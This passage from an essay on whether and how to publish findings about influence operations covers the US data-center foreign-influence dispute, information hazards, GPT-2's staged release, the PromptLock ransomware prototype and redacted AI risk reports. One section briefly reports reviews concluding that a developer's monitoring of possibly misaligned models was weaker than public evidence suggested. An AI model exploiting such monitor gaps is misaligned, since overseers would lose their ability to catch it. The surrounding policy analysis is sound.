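Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected the effects of warnings to accumulate because people hear them repeatedly. That is possible, but people might also get used to the warnings and stop paying attention. Experiments with one article can't distinguish between these outcomes, and the people in their control groups had already heard years of warnings.

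Detection tests are also unlike ordinary reading. *Can You Trust What You See?*, a 2026 study of possible legal evidence, tested 136 people on ten real images and ten synthetic ones each, and participants were told beforehand that some might be AI-generated. People scrolling through a feed get no such notice and see a very different mix. The mix may have little effect on detection, since the proportion of fakes in the five experiments on political speeches barely changed how well people told real from fake. But the proportion still determines how many real items a suspicious person rejects.

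Survey participants usually have to judge an item on the spot. At home, a person who doubts a video of Romney could look up his record on abortion and find that the clip was plausible, and then the warning would have done some good. Someone else might scroll past and keep the doubt. A survey that ends after the rating can't show which response is more common.

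## Can a warning be used against genuine opponents?

People who learn that some accounts are fake may start to doubt the real people who hold the same opinions. Suppose a threat report exposes the marketing firm's forty fake accounts in the container port example. The port's developer takes the report to a public hearing and says that a foreign government is behind the opposition. The anglers at the hearing are real people who worried about their fishing grounds before the firm posted anything, but now they also have to prove they aren't working for foreigners. The developer benefits much as a politician does from the liar's dividend, but by dismissing real people rather than real evidence.

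American opponents of data centers faced this accusation in 2026. Data centers are buildings full of computers that AI companies use to train and run their models. Residents who oppose them complain about electricity bills, water use and noise. Opposition grew quickly, according to two polls by the climate news outlet Heatmap that the blogger Masley cites in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*. Registered voters split evenly in August 2025 on whether they would accept a data center nearby, but by May 2026, 71% were opposed and 21% were in favor.

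A Gallup poll in March 2026 also found that 71% opposed having one in their area. Opposition was 75% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans, according to *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms* (Roth, 2026). Only 53% would oppose a nuclear power plant.

### Blaming China before the report

In early May, *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, described an already spreading theory that China was behind the opposition to US data centers. Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor and television personality, soon made the most specific accusation. He was backing the Stratos Project, a planned 40,000-acre data center campus in Utah, and hundreds of people had protested when local officials approved it.

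O'Leary said on Fox News that his team had examined IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, and found "two cells inside of Utah". He named Alliance for a Better Utah, a progressive advocacy group, and Elevate Strategies, a consultancy that helps Democratic candidates. Fortune (2026) reported that he also claimed to have received tens of thousands of comments from the same batch of IP addresses and to have found links to China in tax filings.

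This evidence was weak. Instagram and X don't show users the IP addresses of people who comment, so O'Leary needed to explain how he had got them. The Alliance said O'Leary had accused it of receiving millions. In *The theory taking the rich by storm*, an NPR report, Brumfiel (2026) checked the group's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. On June 25, O'Leary said he had "no evidence" that China funded either organisation or the three people he had named. According to Masley, Fox News later broadcast a correction, and all but one of those he had accused sued him for defamation.

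Interior Secretary Doug Burgum made a broader claim at an industry event in May. "It's not organic and local, some of this is foreign-sourced dark money," he said, meaning political funding from hidden donors. The foreign money was real. In April, the American Energy Institute had reported that 12 groups opposing data centers had received more than $39 million from foreign donors. But Masley found that the donors were European, that most had given over ten years or more, and that the money was for climate and progressive causes in general. Much of it arrived before the data center boom began.

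Senator Tom Cotton used an even larger figure when he asked the Justice Department to investigate "a network of foreign actors, led by the Chinese Communist Party". His letter mentioned more than $2 billion in foreign-funded donations to American advocacy groups. The figure came from a Bitcoin Policy Institute report and again counted European donors' gifts to hundreds of organisations. Cotton acknowledged that Americans had valid concerns about energy costs, but a reader of the letter could easily think China had paid the $2 billion.

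AI industry groups offered different evidence, a collection of social media posts from abroad. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) quoted posts from accounts in South Asia, Africa and Poland, and described "Indiana Life", a Facebook page run from Bangladesh with 44,000 followers. The groups admitted they couldn't say how many such posts came from China or its proxies.

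A foreign account may have no connection to a foreign government. 404 Media found hundreds of Facebook pages with names like "Life in Texas" posting AI-generated images against data centers, and treated them as the work of spammers following a popular topic. Masley also thought the people running such accounts were probably doing it for money. If so, they posted about data centers because Americans already cared about them.

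### What OpenAI found

On June 10, OpenAI announced that it had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, both likely from China. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026) describes both clusters.

The users in the first cluster probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. They wrote prompts in Chinese asking for short English comments and comic strips that blamed data centers for higher electricity bills. Accounts that were probably fake posted the results on X. OpenAI named this campaign "Data Center Bandwagon". The same users also tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad.

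Much of the campaign's material came from real news. Some of the comics drew on a regional newspaper's reporting about a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available when people need electricity. The accounts posted links to genuine articles alongside the pictures.

The second cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons that criticised US tariffs and technology policy. The users asked for cartoons of President Trump but not of China's leader, Xi Jinping. OpenAI linked the cluster to a network of X accounts that falsely claimed someone had compromised their ChatGPT data.

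OpenAI put the activity in Category One, the lowest on the Breakout Scale, because it had stayed on one platform and showed no sign of breakout. The rating appears after the account of the tariff campaign, and the data center campaign has no separate rating. But OpenAI wrote in its introduction, while discussing the attacks on data centers, that it had found "no evidence of meaningful breakout".

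The company said it publicised such a small operation to help other companies, governments and the public recognise similar attempts, and because it thought the campaign showed which arguments against AI infrastructure Chinese operators were testing. Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, told reporters that "the debate existed already" and that OpenAI had seen no sign that the operators had succeeded in interfering in it.

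### The missing premise

People who used such findings against local residents were relying on a short argument:

1. Foreign accounts promote opposition to data centers.
2. Therefore, opposition to data centers is foreign-made.

OpenAI's report is good evidence for the first statement, but the second follows only if the accounts caused much of the opposition. Showing that would require evidence that many people saw the posts and turned against data centers because of them. One percentage point in a national poll represents more than 2.5 million American adults, and OpenAI found little or no engagement with most of the posts.

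The argument that foreign support makes an opinion foreign is also too broad. It would make both sides of disputes about guns and abortion foreign, because the network that Facebook removed before the 2018 midterms had posted on both.

Some people assert the missing premise without evidence. In an article about bot farms, The Daily Wire said "the bots are prompting states like Maine to pass bans" on new data centers. That is a claim about why legislators acted, so it needs more than a count of bots. It needs evidence from the legislators or their voters, such as signs that they had seen the posts.

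China would plausibly benefit if the opponents won, but that doesn't show that they are wrong about their electricity bills. The capacity auction in the comics did end at the highest price allowed, $333.44 per megawatt-day, and still fell short of the grid operator's reliability target. Those facts are equally relevant whether a resident or a Chinese contractor posts them.

### From 200 accounts to 200,000

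In July, the threat-intelligence company Alethea published a wider analysis, which *The New York Times* covered under a headline about attempts by China, Russia and other countries to inflame the dispute. An updated version, *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026), counted about 700 mentions of data centers in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media between January and June, or about four a day across the three countries. Masley noted that this was a small fraction of the outlets' AI coverage.

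Alethea also found that Storm-1516, the Russian operation known for its invented stories about Zelenskyy, had covertly used imitations of the technology sites TechCrunch and Gizmodo to publish stories attacking a data center in Armenia. One story warned of a magnitude-7.4 earthquake within 35 days. A campaign against an Armenian data center is weak evidence about why people in Utah or Virginia objected to one.

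Most of Alethea's other examples were neither secret nor false. Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, traced many of them to American journalism, including thermal footage that the public broadcaster PBS had aired. Richards thought that listing ordinary reporting alongside Storm-1516's fabrications made the reporting look suspicious.

Alethea said that the opposition was real and that foreign states had not created it. When Richards asked what effect the foreign activity had, the company replied that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact". But it had warned that the activity could lead to stalled permits and abandoned projects if nobody stopped it. Alethea also promotes this research to organisations facing protests over data centers, which have a reason to pay for help with a foreign threat.

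X made the next announcement on August 27, saying its safety team had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which were posting in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy". X did not name the accounts or say who ran them.

*X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) describes how Darren Linvill, one of the Clemson researchers who had measured Storm-1516's reach, looked for the posts in a Clemson archive that keeps data from suspended accounts. He searched for an obscure hashtag about the capacity auction that appeared in X's screenshots. The search returned 90 posts, all from January. Linvill identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement, and thought X had probably suspended them before they could gain followers. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he said.

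Far more people learned about the campaign from X's announcement, which had 3.2 million views, than saw the campaign's own posts. Linvill's search didn't cover all 200 accounts, and some of the others may have reached more people. X could have settled this by releasing their posts and view counts.

The same small campaign also seems to have appeared in several warnings. OpenAI had listed the hashtag in June. Alethea's updated analysis included a comic strip that Chinese-operated accounts made with ChatGPT. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta thought OpenAI had exposed what looked like part of the network that X announced almost three months later. Someone who read all three warnings could easily think investigators had found three separate campaigns.

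DiResta also noticed politicians exaggerating the number of accounts manufacturing opposition to data centers from 200 to 200,000, the size of the whole network. Nobody outside X knows what the other 199,800 accounts were posting about.

### Did the accusations work?

By late summer, the accusation had become part of election campaigns. Tommy Tuberville, the Republican candidate for governor of Alabama, told business leaders in August that "we're getting a lot of negative propaganda from China", according to Alabama Daily News. His Democratic opponent, Doug Jones, was proposing a one-year moratorium on data centers. A major candidate was therefore telling voters who supported the moratorium that Chinese propaganda had influenced people like them.

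The accusations do not seem to have made opposition less popular. University of Pennsylvania surveys found that 61% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area in early August, up 12 percentage points from February and March. O'Leary's accusation may have helped his opponents. Alliance for a Better Utah made a fundraising video about it, and O'Leary scaled back his project under public pressure. But national polls can't show whether some residents stayed away from meetings because they feared being called Chinese agents.

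OpenAI is also hard to blame for most of this. O'Leary and Burgum had made their claims before the company published anything, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee had already asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on foreign influence. OpenAI's report gave people who already believed the theory a real Chinese operation to cite, which O'Leary had been unable to provide.

Both parties face this temptation. DiResta compared the dispute with the years after 2016, when some people on the left blamed "Russian bots" for genuine American opinions. In both cases the operators also benefit, because the accusation exaggerates their power and gives Americans another reason to distrust each other.

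### The case for taking the foreign effort seriously

China's campaign in January reached a small audience, but later ones could succeed. China has a clear motive to slow the construction of American data centers, and its leaders made AI a strategic priority in recommendations for the next five-year plan. It also seems to have tried something similar in 2022, when fake accounts posed as Texans and attacked plans to process rare earths, metals used in electronics and weapons, in Texas and Oklahoma. That campaign also got little engagement, but FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, sees the two as part of a pattern of covert attacks on industries in which the US and China compete.

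The first cluster's operators appear to have been planning for the long term. In internal reports, they discussed building believable personas, keeping backup accounts and combining ordinary posts with Facebook advertising.

OpenAI may also have seen only the careless part of the effort. Linvill thought a Chinese government that was serious about shaping this debate probably wouldn't use OpenAI's own product to do it, which is a reason to doubt that Beijing directed this campaign. But Beijing could be running others that OpenAI can't see, since a Chinese strategy that the company exposed in February emphasised using Chinese models on local computers.

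Other investigators have found more accounts. Radio Big Boy (2026) reported that Graphika had linked 119 fake accounts on ten platforms to Spamouflage, a Chinese state-affiliated operation. Posting on so many platforms would put the activity in at least Category Two. But Dina Sadek of Graphika, quoted by Masley, said research showed that Americans were leading the online reaction against data centers.

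Local politics may be the strongest reason for concern. An operation doesn't need to change national opinion if it can influence a county board, where a few dozen determined people can fill a meeting. In June, the Bitcoin Policy Institute's second report examined 21 local campaigns involving the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small Marxist party. In Prince George's County, Maryland, the party led the campaign, trained residents to knock on doors and ran a petition that gathered 20,000 signatures. The county executive then paused data center permits.

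Some of the party's leaders also lead nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai whose network closely follows Chinese government positions on major international issues. This makes foreign influence more plausible in Maryland than in most places. But the institute did not show that Singham funds the party, which is much older than his network, and it described the national opposition as "real and mostly homegrown". The people who signed the petition also had their own reasons, whoever organised it.

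These are good arguments for investigating such networks and removing their fake accounts while the networks are small. DiResta, who doubted that the campaign had any real audience, still thought X was right to remove it. But none of these arguments shows that foreigners created the existing opposition.

### OpenAI's stake in the dispute

OpenAI had a stake in the dispute. AI companies need more data centers to keep growing, so local opposition threatens OpenAI's business as well as its competitors'. The accounts linked to the second cluster had also attacked the company directly. In its report, OpenAI calls AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership" but does not mention that it would benefit if more communities accepted data centers.

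OpenAI's conflict of interest is a poor reason to reject its account of what the operators did. The company might be expected to exaggerate the campaign's reach, but it gave the campaign the lowest possible rating and acknowledged that the public's concerns already existed. Linvill later searched and found posts with the same hashtag and almost no audience, which supported the main finding.

OpenAI devoted a whole report to two campaigns that reached almost nobody, and it told readers that the attack on OpenAI "should raise concerns". It may well have given the campaigns this much attention because they concerned its own industry, which is a reason to question the report's emphasis. Its reasons for publishing would also apply to tests of propaganda about farming or housing, but a Category One campaign on those subjects might have received only a few pages in a longer report.

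The evidence about the attacks on OpenAI was also less direct than that about data centers. None of the accounts that made the false claims about stolen data appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. The company linked them to the second cluster because they reposted accounts in that cluster and because accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. These links support OpenAI's judgement that the groups were "likely" connected, but outsiders have more reason to check that judgement than to check what users typed into ChatGPT.

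X had a similar conflict, because its owner, Elon Musk, also has AI businesses that need data centers. DiResta argued that platforms would once have encouraged researchers without such a conflict to examine the data. Twitter did this in October 2022, when it released posts from six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the midterms. Outside researchers found that 592,333 of the 705,864 tweets had no likes. If X had released similar data on the data center accounts, journalists could have reported the size of their audience on the first day.

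### Headlines and what OpenAI could have changed

OpenAI said in its report's introduction, rating and conclusion that the campaigns had low reach, and Nimmo repeated this to reporters. Many readers would still have seen only a headline. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) said in the text that the campaigns did not appear to have been effective, but its headline could be read to mean that they had succeeded. SlashGear's headline, *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*, was worse because it attributed to OpenAI the premise that the evidence didn't support.

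OpenAI's title had the same weakness as the first of these. It said that Chinese operations "are targeting" American debates, which describes the operators' aim but not how little they achieved. A better title would have said that a Chinese campaign against data centers had reached almost nobody. The story could still have attracted attention. The headline of PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* ended by saying that the operation had "achieved basically nothing".

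The company could also have told reporters how many accounts or posts it had found. It said only that most posts got little or no engagement. A figure like Linvill's 90 posts is easy to quote and unlikely to be mistaken for a national movement. A separate rating for the data center campaign, next to the description of the comics, would have helped for the same reason.

OpenAI's most useful addition would have been to say directly that the findings were not evidence against local opponents, and to cite the Gallup figures, which were already public. It came close when it called the debate legitimate, but it did not say what that meant for a resident at a planning meeting. It could have disclosed its own interest in the same paragraph.

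These changes would have made honest misunderstandings less likely, but they could not have prevented deliberate misuse or controlled how editors wrote headlines. In August, the headline of Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) blamed China for the anger, although the article cited two polls, called organic opposition "very real" and reported that X had found roughly 200 accounts. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* said in its full headline that the bots had posted "to thousands of followers", which is hard to reconcile with the accounts that Linvill found. The subheading of the Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* said that a bot farm of 200,000 accounts could "manipulate" the debate, although X had used that word only about the roughly 200 accounts.

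## What does a published finding teach an attacker?

An operator who gets nothing from publicity may still learn from a warning. Anyone can download a threat report, in which investigators explain how a group worked and often how it was caught.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) named this danger in *Information Hazards*. He defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". This excludes false information, so OpenAI's first rating of Stop News, which was a mistake, was not an information hazard even if it helped the operators. Bostrom catalogued the ways true information can do harm, but did not try to measure how common they are.

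A data hazard comes from specific details that someone can use, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. In October 2020, CISA and the FBI described the script that Iranian operators had used to collect voter records. State officials could then use the description to check their websites for the same flaw, but anyone who wanted the records could also use it to look for that flaw.

An idea hazard is dangerous even without such details, because a capable person can work them out. The people behind Matryoshka emailed their own fakes to fact-checkers and asked them to investigate. Anyone who reads that sentence could copy the tactic with a free email account.

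Sometimes an idea is already public, and the harm comes from drawing attention to it. Bostrom called this an attention hazard. Adversaries have to find the effective methods among countless ways to do harm, and defenders narrow the search when they discuss what worries them most. Before NewsGuard published its chatbot audit in March 2025, John Mark Dougan had boasted that Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. With its warning, NewsGuard told other operators that this method, out of all the ways to spread a false story, seemed to work.

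Bostrom also described a signalling hazard, in which a message indirectly reveals some hidden quality of its sender. He was mostly thinking of reputation, as when academics avoid a subject because it attracts cranks, but the definition also fits a threat report, which reveals what the publisher's investigators can see. When OpenAI described the progress reports that Dark Clark's operators had written with ChatGPT, it showed other operators that its staff could read such reports. An operator who read this could use a different model to write reports to their boss.

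The most useful thing an influence operator can learn from a report may be what a laboratory can detect. Most operators already know old techniques such as inventing journalists and copying websites, but it is hard for them to find out what a laboratory can detect without getting caught themselves.

### Who gains more?

Defenders also learn from publications. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out how to judge whether risky research helps defenders more than attackers.

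Publication helps attackers who can use a method but would not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe called this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Publication makes little difference to people who would have discovered the method anyway, or who couldn't use it even with instructions. It helps defenders if they didn't already know about the problem, if more people start working on it, and if there is a solution that they can put into practice widely.

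Suppose 40 operators could use a trick that makes a false story look like local news, and each operator who knows it fools 1,000 people a year. Ten already know it, and the other 30 are skilled enough to use it but not to discover it themselves. If a researcher publishes the trick, all 40 will use it, but defenders can also respond. The table shows how the number of people fooled depends on that response.

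| Operators who already know the trick | Defenders' response after publication | People fooled before | People fooled after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 40 | A software fix that stops 95% of attempts | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 10 of 40 | A filter that stops 75% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 of 40 | A public warning that stops 10% | 10,000 | 36,000 |
| 38 of 40 | The same public warning | 38,000 | 36,000 |

In the first three rows, publication makes the trick four times as common, so defenders have to stop three quarters of the attempts to keep the harm from rising. In the last row, even a weak warning is worth publishing, because nearly every operator already knew the trick.

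Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They left out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public scrutiny of laboratories, and said that their framework should be only one part of deciding whether to publish.

They were also writing about research that might give people a new ability. A threat report describes something that at least one operator has already done, and often many have. Most threat reports are therefore closer to the last row of the table than to the third. The exceptions are reports that reveal how defenders found the operation, since the operators probably didn't know that.

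The form of a publication affects who can use it. A scientific insight mostly helps capable attackers, who can build the rest themselves. Finished code helps less skilled ones, and a trained model helps people who can't afford to train their own. A government agency might learn more from a description of how a platform links fake accounts than from a prompt it could copy, while a small marketing firm might learn more from the prompt.

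### Bugs, people and language models

Many arguments for publishing AI research come from software security, where researchers usually warn a software company about a flaw privately and tell the public later. This works well because programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and the company can send it to millions of computers over the internet. There is also a constant supply of attackers, who might have found the flaw themselves.

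Locks are a case where a fix is harder to distribute. In 2003, the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He acknowledged that there was no simple and fully effective remedy short of giving up master keys. Blaze came from a field that valued disclosure, but locksmiths called him irresponsible.

Human habits are harder still to change. Shevlane and Dafoe discussed criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the phone. The trick worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that is normally sensible and that no software update can remove. Some people had suggested simply warning society about fake text, but Shevlane and Dafoe replied that constant suspicion would be a burden and might make people distrust true information. Ternovski and colleagues later found this distrust in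 their experiments on deepfake warnings.

A language model's general weaknesses are often more like human credulity than like a software bug. Its tendency to treat unreliable web pages as accurate comes from training, not from a line of code that programmers can correct. Further training may reduce this tendency without eliminating it for every question. Blocking individual propaganda sites doesn't remove the weakness either, so chatbots still repeated the false accusation against James Talarico 19 months after NewsGuard's audit.

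Who runs the model also matters. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once. It can't change copies that people have downloaded, and an operator using one would have no reason to install a safer version.

### The staged release of GPT-2

The best-known attempt to delay the spread of this kind of knowledge began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, which was unusual then. According to OpenAI's account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company feared that people would use the model to generate fake news, impersonate others in emails, or automate abuse on social media.

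OpenAI therefore published only the smallest version at first, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It withheld the larger versions and the training data. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May and later the two largest, with 774 million and 1.5 billion. The full release took nine months. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the purpose as allowing time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

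OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from software security, and its critics also drew on that field. Aaron Gokaslan and another master's student at Brown University built and published their own copy to show that a malicious person could do the same. Gokaslan pointed out that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected to the delay, saying such models weren't dangerous. When Salesforce published its own model, he accepted that they were dangerous but argued that the danger made openness more important, because researchers needed the tools to prepare defences.

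A team at the University of Washington took a similar view and built a model, Grover, to write fake news. They published the code and at first gave the largest version only to researchers who emailed them. Grover could also help detect AI-written articles, but when the team discarded the articles the detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless they trained the detector on many such articles. An operator with a copy of the detector could do the same filtering before publishing. Shevlane and Dafoe considered this a reason not to make a detector freely available.

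OpenAI reported "minimal evidence of misuse" and cited this as one reason for releasing the largest versions. This finding may mean that the delay worked, that the model was less useful to operators than OpenAI had feared, or that nobody noticed the misuse. The students' copy makes it harder to credit the delay, because once they had published it, operators who lacked the skill to build their own could use it.

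Later events partly justified the fear. AI did help the operators of DCWeekly publish more propaganda, although propagandists still have to find an audience. If OpenAI's delay gained any time, it did so years before language models became good enough for operators to use routinely.

Delay can also fail for practical reasons. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service ahead of the planned release of the model itself. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the model leaked after 12 days.

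### Do operators read the reports?

Some operators read what researchers publish about them. The Social Design Agency's staff collected these publications, perhaps partly to learn which of their tactics researchers had discovered.

It is harder to show that the firm changed its methods because of what it read. It planned to replace links to cloned websites with pictures because of restrictions on its Facebook advertisements, which its staff would have noticed without reading any report.

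In February 2026, OpenAI exposed a Chinese plan to use models on local computers. The operators may have learned to do this from OpenAI's earlier reports, which would have given them a good reason, but they might also have wanted a cheaper model or preferred a Chinese one.

There is more evidence of operators who didn't adapt. Matryoshka's operators still worked only on weekdays two years after Atanasova and colleagues pointed out this habit. The people behind Stop News were using ChatGPT again in 2025, although OpenAI had named their operation the year before.

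An operator can have sensible reasons not to adapt to a published finding. New accounts are cheap and careful disguise takes time, so an operator paid for volume may lose more by slowing down than by getting caught. If the sponsor treats exposure as success, the operator has even less reason to hide.

However, defenders mostly see the operators who failed to learn. Suppose 100 operators use ChatGPT, and 20 of them read OpenAI's reports and switch to a model they run on their own computers. OpenAI will keep catching the other 80 making familiar mistakes, but it will stop seeing the 20, just as it would if they had given up. The known cases therefore show that many operators ignore what defenders publish, but not how many have learned from it.

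### PromptLock, a false alarm

Researchers can also cause trouble by building an attack themselves. On August 27, 2025, the Slovak cybersecurity company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered "the first AI-powered ransomware". Ransomware is malicious software that usually locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The program, which ESET named PromptLock, used a freely available language model to write its attack code as it ran, and could automatically select whether to steal files or lock them.

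Two days later, ESET learned that PromptLock was a university prototype. Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University's engineering school, and his colleagues had built it to show that a language model could carry out a complete attack, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. They called it "Ransomware 3.0". During routine testing, they had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files, without clearly marking where it came from. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reported that the prototype didn't work outside the laboratory.

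ESET's announcement did say it considered PromptLock a proof of concept, meaning something built to demonstrate an idea, but added that the threat was "very real". A headline about the first AI-powered ransomware was much more memorable than the proof-of-concept label. ESET had good evidence that somebody had built the software, but a file on a scanning website doesn't show that anyone has used it against a victim.

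ESET added an attention hazard by telling everyone, including criminals, that the method looked convincing enough to worry a security company. It did not create the idea hazard, because the researchers were publishing a paper about the idea anyway. Nobody has shown that a criminal copied the prototype. The general warning was also correct, since SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* noted that hackers were already using AI in file encryption and extortion attacks. The researchers could probably have prevented the mistake by putting the university's name in the file.

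### What publishers leave out

Publishers of threat reports differ in what they disclose. Anthropic lists web domains and account names. In the data center case, OpenAI published a hashtag but not the number of accounts or posts, while X published the number of accounts but not their names. Microsoft has given operations names such as Storm-1516, which help investigators elsewhere tell when they are discussing the same operation.

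Many of these details would teach an operator very little. The operator chose the hashtag and registered the domains, so publishing them reveals only which ones defenders have found. But they are very useful to outsiders. Darren Linvill needed only a hashtag to check the size of the data center campaign's audience. A description of how a laboratory spotted the accounts could help an operator avoid detection next time, so it makes sense to withhold that, but the same reason doesn't justify leaving out the number of posts.

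Outsiders can rarely judge such omissions, because they don't know what is missing. Anthropic's risk reports on its own models are an exception. The company has let METR, an independent AI evaluator, see more than the public can. The reports are not about influence operations, but they show how much withheld evidence can matter.

Redactions sometimes matter little. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers saw drafts with and without the redactions and thought the redactions were justified on balance. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed a later report whose public version lacked five passages. The reviewers still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as Anthropic. It stated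 that the companies had redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a different result in the next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which used the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 report. They thought Anthropic was probably right that misaligned models, those that act against their developers' intentions, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards.

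Someone who read only the public version could therefore have reached the same conclusion for a worse reason. The difference will matter as models improve, since a risk that is low only because models lack a capability won't stay low once they gain it.

Examples of what a monitor missed could help somebody evade it, which is a good reason to withhold them. They could also embarrass the company that runs the monitor. Without seeing the examples, a reader can't tell which concern mattered more. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review itself, but Jurkovic and colleagues reported that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

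Anthropic withheld much more the following month. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bostrom used a separate term, competitiveness hazard, for the risk that information will strengthen a rival. A faster race between AI companies might endanger the public too. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, so outsiders have more reason to question them than to question a redaction that kept a method from criminals.

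METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether the findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal, and that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. In 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* had proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access to a model. This would partly address the second problem, because auditors would have less reason to fear losing access over an unflattering finding.

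An adversary can learn something even from a visible redaction. Bostrom warned that people who notice an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. His example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. Anthropic's competitors may have learned from METR's table where to look, but without the table, readers would not have known how much of the evidence they were taking on trust.

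## When should a finding be published, and in what form?

A defender who stays silent about an influence operation avoids publicizing it or teaching its operator how to evade detection. But silence also does harm, which is easy to overlook because the people harmed often don't know what they missed.

If a finding isn't published, other defenders may fail to connect one operation to another. OpenAI might have missed the link between a later operation and one it had stopped in 2024 if Anthropic had not published the findings that connected them. Victims who don't know about an operation can't protect themselves from it. One author, for example, didn't know that the International Burke Institute was using her name. And if the story comes out anyway, the public may first hear it as a rumour or a leak.

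### Two late warnings

By the summer of 2016, US intelligence agencies were confident that Russia had hacked the Democratic Party. The government did not publicly blame Russia until October 7, a month before the presidential election. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2020 that officials had feared that a warning would look partisan and might itself reduce confidence in the vote. This was a reasonable worry, since Donald Trump was already telling supporters that the election would be rigged.

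The delay made the warning easy to miss. Within hours, *The Washington Post* had published a recording of Trump boasting about groping women, and WikiLeaks had begun releasing emails stolen from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman. The warning also covered only hacking and leaks. Facebook did not disclose the Internet Research Agency's advertisements until September 2017. That same month, the Department of Homeland Security told 21 states that Russian hackers had targeted their election systems the year before. Some of the officials who ran those elections had not known this. An earlier warning would have given them more time to check their systems, even if it had changed no votes.

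In Romania, the disclosure came between the two rounds of a presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had placed far behind, won the first round on November 24, 2024, with about 23% of the vote. On December 4, President Klaus Iohannis released declassified intelligence documents about a coordinated TikTok campaign for Georgescu. The documents described about 25,000 accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the first round. Two days later, the Constitutional Court annulled the election, although Romanians abroad had already started voting in the second round.

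People soon disputed the evidence. The documents compared the campaign to Russian operations elsewhere, but they gave outsiders little to check and did not prove that Russia had run it. Later that month, the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that tax officials had traced the money for one influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition. The party's campaign had ended up promoting Georgescu. In January 2025, the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, said that a court should not annul an election on the basis of classified intelligence alone.

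None of this shows that Russia was uninvolved. But the same documents would have been a much better basis for warning voters and TikTok in mid-November than for cancelling more than 9 million votes in December. If the authorities knew enough in November to give that warning, they lost the chance to take a smaller step that needed less proof by waiting.

### A simple decision rule

A defender should publish a finding if the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm:

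B > R + O + T + A

B is the benefit to defenders and the public. R is the harm from spreading the operation's claims further, O is the harm from rewarding the operator, T is the harm from lost trust in true information, and A is the harm from what attackers learn. Each letter stands for the difference publication makes, so harm that would happen anyway doesn't count.

A defender needs a common unit to add these up. For the container port, it could be the number of people who believe a fake claim about the port or reject a true one. All the numbers below are invented.

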